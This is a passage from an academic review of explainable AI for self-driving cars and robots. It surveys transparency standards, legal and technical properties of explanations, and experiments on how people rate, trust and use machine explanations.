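They also concede that the three kinds of understanding overlap. Moving from affectees to users to engineers mostly means adding information, and they suspect that people rarely have the goals of several groups at once. A lawyer for an injured passenger might be an exception, since the case could depend on what would have prevented the crash, what the manufacturer promised and what failed inside the car. But separating the three kinds has a practical advantage for companies, because only engineers need the details that companies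 most want to keep secret.

The IEEE's transparency standard, P7001, also separates audiences. The draft that Winfield and colleagues describe has different scales for users, the general public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or other expert advisers in court cases. Each scale runs from 0 (no transparency) to 5. On the users' scale, basic information about how the system works is level 1, a function that answers "why did you do that?" is level 3, and one that answers "what would you do if…?" is level 4. A car could therefore reach level 3 for passengers and only level 1 for accident investigators. The levels grade the information a system makes available, and would not help designers choose between the cyclist answer and the full one.

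### Explanations that cannot replace each other

Yao (2021), in *Explanatory Pluralism in Explainable AI*, classifies explanations by what they are for. There are four kinds, illustrated here with the car:

- **Diagnostic** explanations expose the inner mechanism, such as which detectors reported an obstacle and which rules applied.
- **Explication** explanations make an output understandable, as the cyclist answer does for some passengers.
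- **Expectation** explanations give stable generalizations, such as "the car brakes hard whenever two detectors report an obstacle and a cyclist is alongside".
- **Role** explanations justify using the system by describing its place in society. An example would be a regulator's reasons for allowing cars with these rules on public roads.

Yao relies on the philosopher James Woodward's account of causes, in which X causes Y if changing X would change Y or its probability. Different explanations identify different things people could change. If someone asks why a program classifies images as it does, one answer cites features of the images, and another cites how common each label was in a dataset. A person could act on the first answer by altering an image and on the second by altering the data. Yao would judge each explanation by whether it helps people make the change they want.

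Adding detail to one kind of explanation doesn't turn it into another. One could in principle describe a program by the movement of electrons in the processor, but that description would not reveal the general rules the program follows. Yao also separates whether an explanation is true from whether it produces understanding.

Yao is surely right that a diagnostic explanation can't replace a role explanation. No amount of information about the detectors would show that the regulator was right to allow the car on the road. But people can still compare two explanations of the same kind, for example by testing which generalization better predicts the car's braking. One explanation can also serve two purposes. The full answer, for example, makes the braking understandable and helps the passenger predict what the car will do.

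Deciding first what an explanation is for also helps when interpreting vague legal requirements. European data protection law entitles people to "meaningful information" about some automated decisions. *Explanation and the Right to Explanation* points out that "an opaque algorithm made the decision" is meaningful information of a sort, though inadequate for most purposes. Only the purpose determines what else the explanation must contain.

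### What engineers measure and what the law requires

In *How should an explanation be?* (2025), Bringas Colmenarejo, State and Comandé compared five properties that engineers want explanations of machine-learning models to have with five that European law requires. For the technical list, they started with three well-known publications, went through related papers and kept the properties that all of them shared. For the legal list, they started with three earlier surveys of EU requirements, added a distinction between explaining a decision and justifying it, and re-examined the laws.

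| Technical property | What it measures | Legal counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity | How easy the explanation is to understand, for example by the number of conditions in a rule | Intelligibility |
| Fidelity | How often the explanation predicts the model's output | Truthfulness |
| Accuracy | How often the explanation predicts the correct answer for new data | Truthfulness |
| Robustness | Whether similar cases get similar explanations | Truthfulness |
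| Homogeneity | Whether fidelity is the same for different groups of people | Truthfulness |

The other three legal properties have no direct technical counterpart. Normativity means giving the information that the relevant laws require, and purposefulness means serving the aims of those laws, such as protecting people from harm. Accessibility means people can easily obtain the explanation, which depends on things like a company's website rather than on the explanation itself.

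Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues arrange the properties in a procedure. Normativity and purposefulness come first, because they determine what information an explanation must contain and therefore which method can produce it. The technical properties, truthfulness and intelligibility, then determine how good the explanation is. Finally, the designers check the result against the legal aims and start again if it falls short. The procedure does not remove the conflict between detail and brevity.

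The lists differ partly because the law covers the whole decision-making process, while most technical properties concern only the model. Another difference is that engineers can measure all five technical properties, whereas Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues think the legal ones require judgment in each case.

Truthfulness and fidelity match less well than the table suggests. Fidelity compares outputs, so an explanation could get a perfect score and still be false about the process. But the reasons European public authorities give for a decision must be the real ones. Fidelity is also an average over many cases, so it can't show whether a particular answer to the passenger was true.

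Neither list includes responsibility or constrictiveness. This may be partly because keeping only the properties that every paper shares favours established measures. Some of the laws they discuss do contain something similar to responsibility. For example, an EU regulation requires online marketplaces to publish the main factors that determine their rankings, with reasons for the relative importance of each. Companies must therefore select the important factors and compare them.

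### The Manchester and Leeds project

Research on responsibility at Manchester and Leeds could eventually connect the concept to justification. The University of Leeds' *Computational Agent Responsibility* page lists a publicly funded research project that ran from January 2022 to June 2024. The University of Manchester's page of the same name describes the aim as a framework for the responsibility of autonomous systems that philosophers could defend and engineers could build and verify. The page mentions "sophisticated explanations" only as something the work would help make possible later.

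Explanation was also a minor subject at the Computational Agent Responsibility Project's workshop. The clearest discussion in the book of abstracts, *Formalising Responsibility* (2023), is Virginia Dignum's summary of a "glass box" for AI systems. Designers translate moral values into precise norms for a system's inputs and outputs, then monitor whether the system follows them. People can see how the designers interpreted each value, even if they can't see inside the system. In the driving example, an inspector could use records of the car's surroundings and movements to check that it never changes lane beside a cyclist. This check would show that the car obeys the norm, but not why it stayed in its lane on a particular occasion.

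Two of the project's researchers, Joe Collenette and Michael Fisher, also contributed to *Towards Forward Responsibility in BDI Agents* (Cardoso, Ferrando and colleagues, 2023), which covers responsibilities that guide an agent's future decisions. These are role responsibilities, not causal ones. Each has a priority that helps the agent choose what to do, and agents that share a responsibility can raise or lower its priority according to how many of them are already working on it. An agent built this way could explain that it neglected one task because another had higher priority. The explanation would be faithful, and people could then argue about whether the priorities were right.

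### Whether a single score is possible

A single score can't suit everyone, because people should rank the same answers differently depending on what they want to know. The cyclist answer is better than the full answer for a passenger who wonders why the car didn't change lane, but the full answer is better for an engineer who wants to reproduce the braking.

Designers might be able to combine the criteria into a single score for one kind of asker with one kind of question. A weighted sum works only if the amount of brevity an asker would give up to rule out another alternative doesn't depend on how well the explanation meets the other criteria. Faithfulness probably breaks this condition, because brevity is worth little in a false explanation. Designers would then have to require every explanation to be faithful and add up only the other criteria.

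An experiment could largely settle whether the criteria can be combined into a single score. Researchers could write explanations that differ on one criterion at a time and give them to passengers, engineers and accident investigators. Each group would have a task with a known answer, such as predicting a self-driving car's next action, finding a fault or identifying what caused a crash. If one set of weights on the criteria predicted success within a task, engineers could use a score for that task. If the weights kept changing even when the task and the type of question stayed the same, engineers should stop looking for a score.

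Asking people to rate the explanations would not be enough. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* asked participants whether an explanation seemed complete, had sufficient detail and was useful to their goals, but nobody can tell from reading an explanation whether it matches what happened inside the machine. Zhou and Danks similarly warn that self-reports measure whether people find a system intelligible, not whether they understand what they need to.

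Justification would remain hard to score even with better experiments. Researchers can check whether a passenger correctly predicted the next hard stop, but to check whether the passenger correctly judged that the car *should* have stopped, they would first have to agree on what it should have done.

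## What experiments show about the explanations people value

Designers who want to weight the criteria need to know how much people care about each one. Researchers have mostly studied this by asking people to rate explanations. The ratings are useful but easy to over-interpret, because people may be responding to how well the explanation is written or to what the system did.

### Explaining a car by its purpose

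The final version of *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior*, which a team at the University of Edinburgh published in 2025, distinguishes four kinds of explanation:

- **Teleological** explanations cite a purpose, such as "the car stopped to let the pedestrians cross".
- **Mechanistic** explanations cite what came before, such as "the car stopped because it ran out of fuel".
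- **Counterfactual** explanations describe how things could have gone differently, such as "if there had been no pedestrians, the car would not have stopped".
- **Descriptive** explanations only restate what happened.

The researchers made 14 animated videos, each 5 to 15 seconds long, that show a blue car from above. In one, the car brakes suddenly when a ball rolls out from behind a truck, and a child follows the ball. In another, it slows for a blind corner and then stops for pedestrians.

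In the first stage, 54 people watched seven videos each. They learned where the blue car was going and wrote an explanation of each kind in their own words. The researchers told half of them that the car was self-driving and the other half only that it was a car. For the second stage, they recruited 382 other people and excluded 26 who failed attention checks. Each rater watched one video and scored 13 of its explanations on five-point scales. The raters did not see the descriptive explanations. Each of the other 986 received five to seven ratings. Scores for satisfaction, completeness and detail were so closely correlated that the researchers averaged them into one measure of quality.

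The study's main finding is that people rated explanations by purpose above counterfactual ones, with an estimated advantage of 0.09 (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.13). Mechanistic explanations had a similar advantage of 0.10 (0.05 to 0.14). These effects are small, and ratings differed much more within each kind of explanation than between kinds. In the video with the pedestrians, for example, one explanation by purpose, that the car was obeying traffic laws and keeping the pedestrians safe, averaged 4.8, while another, that it just followed the directions, averaged 2.06.

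Raters also scored whether each explanation helped them judge when to trust the car. On this measure, the other two kinds each had an advantage of only 0.04 over counterfactual explanations, and the confidence interval for the advantage of explanations by purpose included zero.

The more an explanation seemed to raters to mention the car's goals, desires or intentions, the higher they rated its quality, even if the writer had been asked for a different kind of explanation. This predicted quality ratings better than references to other road users, the road layout or traffic laws did. Most explanations (73%) contained at least two kinds.

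Part of this preference may come from the study's design. Unlike the writers, the raters did not know where the car was going, so an explanation that mentioned the car's goal could tell them something a real passenger would usually already know.

The counterfactual explanations were also at a disadvantage, because the researchers asked writers to describe changes to the scene that would make the car act differently, which is not quite the same as asking them to explain what it did. When the researchers asked for a purpose, they asked a contrastive question: why the car took these actions "over different actions". The result is therefore no evidence against contrastive explanations. A counterfactual can also express a purpose if it changes the action instead of the cause, as in "If the car had not stopped, it would have run over the pedestrians."

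In earlier experiments, people had favoured counterfactual explanations. In one, by Celar and Byrne, a program determined whether people were over the drink-drive limit, and participants were more satisfied when they read how much less a person would have had to drink to be under the limit than when they read that five units had put them over. The Edinburgh researchers suggest that the results differ because people think of a car as an agent with goals, but don't think of a program that applies a simple rule in that way. That is plausible, although the experiments also differed in other ways, including who wrote the explanations.

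Calling the car self-driving made no significant difference to the ratings. This shows that people write equally good explanations of human and automated driving, and mention goals about as often in both. Because the raters' questions always referred to a self-driving car, the result doesn't show whether they would judge a human driver's explanation the same way.

The study is most informative about selectiveness, since it shows which causes and purposes people like to hear about. It cannot test faithfulness, because the people who wrote the explanations guessed at reasons from an animation, and there was no driving model whose decisions they could have described correctly or incorrectly. In the driving example, "the car braked to avoid a collision" would probably get good ratings, but avoiding collisions was the engineers' purpose when they wrote the rules, and the car's program only applies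 them. The researchers warn that a company could use this kind of language after an accident to draw attention away from its designers.

### Length, causes and alternatives

Longer explanations got better ratings in the Edinburgh study, and so did those that seemed to mention more causes. But in Winikoff's survey, people trusted a robot and a drone more after reading the shorter, contrastive explanations.

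The conflict is smaller than it looks, because the Edinburgh researchers did not control how long the explanations were. Writers chose the length, and those who took more trouble probably wrote explanations that were both longer and better. Counterfactual explanations were the longest on average, at about 25 words, but got the lowest ratings, so people were not simply rewarding length. To measure the effect of length, researchers would have to add or remove facts while keeping everything else the same. Ahn and colleagues came closer to this, and people ranked their complete explanations first overall.

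The explanations in the Edinburgh study were also short, and few were close to 90 words. The full answer in the driving example has 28 words, and the cyclist answer has four. The ratings are no evidence that 28 words are too many for a passenger who has time to read them, or that people would enjoy a page-long explanation.

There is less evidence about how people react to hearing which alternatives a machine ruled out. In *Generating Justifications for Norm-Related Agent Decisions* (2019), people judged a conversation with a shop robot like Arnold and colleagues', which explains why it did not steal. They rated whether they understood what the robot was trying to communicate and how it made decisions, and whether they trusted it to obey norms in a principled way. They trusted it significantly more when it used the researchers' full method than a variant called the surface condition (p = .004).

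In one version of the conversation, the robot stated its rule as "always not leave the store and holding thing and not bought thing". Any customer would find that odd, but bad phrasing doesn't make a robot follow its rules less reliably. The trust result seems to be mainly about how to word a rule. It leaves open whether people want to hear about every alternative or only the one they had in mind.

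### Defending a broken norm

Machines that work among people will sometimes have to break one norm to keep another. *The Power of Justifications to Repair Human-Robot Trust, Even Under Moral Disagreement* reports three experiments, with 3,596 participants, on what a robot should say afterwards. A mere explanation gives the robot's reason for acting. A justification also states which norms and values the action upheld. A hypothetical care robot that wakes a sleeping patient could explain that it needed to check her pulse, and could justify this by adding that her safety matters more than uninterrupted sleep.

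Justifications reduced moral disapproval and restored the robot's perceived trustworthiness more than explanations did, even among people who thought the robot had done the wrong thing. The paper concludes that people blame the robot for the particular violation but still credit it with the ability to make trustworthy decisions in general.

The large sample and the replication make this good evidence that people want normative reasons and respond to them, but they do not show that the reasons were good. When a justification improves the opinion of someone who still thinks the action was wrong, it may have told them something useful about how the robot will behave in other cases, but only if the robot's program gives some weight to the values it cites. Ratings of disapproval and trustworthiness would be the same if the program gave those values no weight. The robot would then be what Arnold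 and colleagues call manipulative, and it would have gained trust it did not deserve.

Other experiments have found similar effects on trust. In *When Robots Say No* (2025), people played a firefighting game with a robot teammate that at one point declined to help immediately. When the robot explained itself, trust recovered to a level that was lower on average than its earlier level, but not significantly different. The researchers do not know whether trust would also have recovered without an explanation if the game had gone on longer.

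*REX* (2024) describes a robot that repairs its own failures and explains what it did. People trusted it much more than a robot that took no action, and were much more satisfied with it. The repair alone could have raised trust and satisfaction, so this comparison can't show how much the explanation contributed. One participant took the explanation as proof that the repair was deliberate and well considered, and also drew a conclusion about blame from it: "Clearly, the fault was not on the robot."

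Explaining is only one way to win back trust. *A Robot Should Compensate for Its Mistakes* compares explanation with apology, denial, compensation and silence, and describes earlier findings on repairing trust as mixed.

Small changes in wording can shift blame too. *The impact of action descriptions on attribution of moral responsibility towards robots* reports how people judged robots and humans whose actions turned out well or badly. When the stories described the robot as if it had mental states, people held it more responsible for bad consequences than for good ones. When the researchers removed that language and clarified the question about responsibility, people instead gave more praise for good consequences than blame for bad ones. Because the researchers changed the stories and the question together, it is hard to tell which change mattered. Lima and colleagues found that making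 a system explainable did not change how much people blamed it, so perhaps the vocabulary of an explanation matters more than whether there is one.

All of this concerns responsibility in the sense of blame. Neither these studies nor Gerstenberg and Lagnado's test of the measure examined whether people prefer to hear about the cause with the highest degree of responsibility.

### What people ask after a crash

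Researchers can also ask people what they want to know before giving them any explanation. Patel (2026), in *Attention to Context Is What xAI Needs*, interviewed 26 people about a series of accidents involving Autopilot, Tesla's driver assistance system. Between January 2018 and January 2022, Teslas using Autopilot hit stationary emergency and road maintenance vehicles in 16 crashes. On average, Autopilot stopped controlling the car less than one second before impact.

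The group included engineers, AI developers, drivers, police officers, lawyers and judges. Patel read them a description of the crashes and asked what they would want to know from the system about its decisions. They asked about five subjects:

| Subject | People who asked about it |
|---|---|
| Why the car did not detect the vehicles | 24 |
| Why it did not steer away or brake | 20 |
| Why Autopilot disengaged when it did | 17 |
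| How engineers had designed and trained the system | 16 |
| Why it did not warn the driver | 6 |

Participants were interested in detection even though Patel's question was about steering, braking and acceleration. Patel counted 23 people who asked about more than one of the system's actions. One participant who said they did not want an explanation still had questions about detection, disengagement and design.

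A single person's "why?" could contain several foils. One engineer wanted to know why the car had not seen the obstacle, why it had trouble with emergency vehicles in particular, and why it had not avoided them when it was built to do so. The engineer also asked how many obstacles the system had avoided before it hit this one. Winikoff's method could handle some of these foils, but a record of one crash doesn't show how many obstacles the system had avoided earlier, and it reveals little about design and training. The interviews therefore support Buiten and colleagues' view that people judging an accident need information about more than a single decision.

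The professional groups did not clearly differ in the subjects they raised, but they phrased their questions differently. Engineers and AI developers tended to look for a root cause, while police officers, judges and lawyers tended to ask who or what was to blame. This counts slightly against proposals to give each audience different information, since the groups wanted to know about much the same events. But with only two judges, two lawyers and at most five people in any group, the interviews could easily have missed a real difference. Patel also could not recruit any crash investigators.

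These interviews are useful evidence about selectiveness, because they show which topics an explanation of such a crash should cover. The many questions about steering and braking also suggest that people want to hear about alternatives. The interviewees didn't rate any answers, so we don't know which answers would have satisfied them or whether they would have noticed a false one.

### When to give the explanation

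A passenger can use an explanation only if it arrives in time. *Timing Matters* (Bairy, Hajnorouzi and colleagues, 2025) reports that earlier research shows explanations given before an action improve trust and understanding, but does not establish how far in advance they should come. Its model of attention predicted that people need a window of about three seconds.

In one experiment, 17 people played a two-part computer game. The first part measured how quickly they responded to simple cues made of colours and words. In the second, a brief cue told them which colour of coin to collect, and they had to act on it amid distractions. They took 2.58 seconds on average, close to the predicted time, and reported moderate mental demand and time pressure.

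The experiment is a reasonable check on the model, but a cue about coins tells people what to do without giving a reason. How long people take to act on it does not show that an explanation given three seconds ahead works better than one given five seconds ahead or one second afterwards. Nor does it show what the explanation should contain, except that it should be short. The experiment does not test whether the explanation is true or justifies the action.

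The result also has limited use for sudden decisions. A car travelling at 50 km/h covers about 36 metres in 2.58 seconds. With that much warning, the car in the driving example might not need to brake hard. Passengers will usually get the explanation for an emergency stop afterwards, when there is time for the full answer. Advance notice makes more sense for planned manoeuvres such as overtaking, or for handing control back to a driver.

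### What ratings leave out

Most of these experiments measured satisfaction, trust or blame. An explanation that justifies nothing can do well on all three, and so can a false one, since participants don't see the process that produced the action.

How plausible an explanation sounds can affect trust by itself. Lebrun, Bartneck and Vonasch, in *Plausible Explanations Reduce Phantom Cost Perception in HRI*, studied what happens when a robot makes an offer that seems too generous, such as a cookie together with $2. People tend to imagine hidden risks or bad intentions unless they hear a good enough reason. In earlier experiments, the robot explained that it had eaten cookies with friends. Implausible reasons like this made people more suspicious and less trusting. They were right to doubt that reason, but plausibility is only a rough guide to truth. For example, "a reflection looked like a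 cyclist" sounds like a poor excuse, but it could be true of a car with a faulty sensor.

How highly people rate an explanation can also differ from how well they can use it. The Edinburgh study does not show whether the explanations its raters liked would help anyone predict what a car will do. The study of robots' ethical principles did test prediction, but a false explanation can also help people predict correctly.

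Researchers could separate these things if they controlled the machine as well as the explanation. They could simulate the car in the driving example, so that they know exactly why it brakes, and then vary three things independently:

1. **Whether the explanation is true.** Some people would read that the car's rules left only braking hard, and others that it had compared the risks and chosen the safest manoeuvre.
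2. **Whether the explanation cites a norm.** Half of the explanations would add that preventing injuries matters more than a comfortable ride.
3. **Whether the braking was right.** The obstacle would be either a child or a drifting plastic bag, with nobody behind the car, so that people who could see the road would agree about what it should have done.

This gives eight versions. The explanations should be equally long and well written, and each participant should see only one. In *When to Explain?*, Chen, Liao and Sundar (2024) moved toward this design by studying the timing of explanations with both biased and unbiased AI systems, since trust is a mistake when the system is biased and may be reasonable when it is not.

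Participants would first rate their satisfaction, their trust and how much they blamed the car. They would then predict what it would do in a new scene with the same obstacle and cyclist, plus a coach close behind. The program ignores the coach and brakes hard, but someone who believed that the car compares risks would expect it to take the coach into account. If the false explanation got ratings as high as the true one but led to worse predictions, that would show directly that ratings can fail to reveal when an explanation is unfaithful. The researchers would know which explanation was true because they wrote the program, so they would not have to infer it from the predictions.

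Finally, participants would say whether the car should have braked. Citing a norm should reduce blame when a child was in the road, but do little when the object was a plastic bag. If the explanation reduced blame equally in both cases, it would be calming people without helping them judge what the car did.
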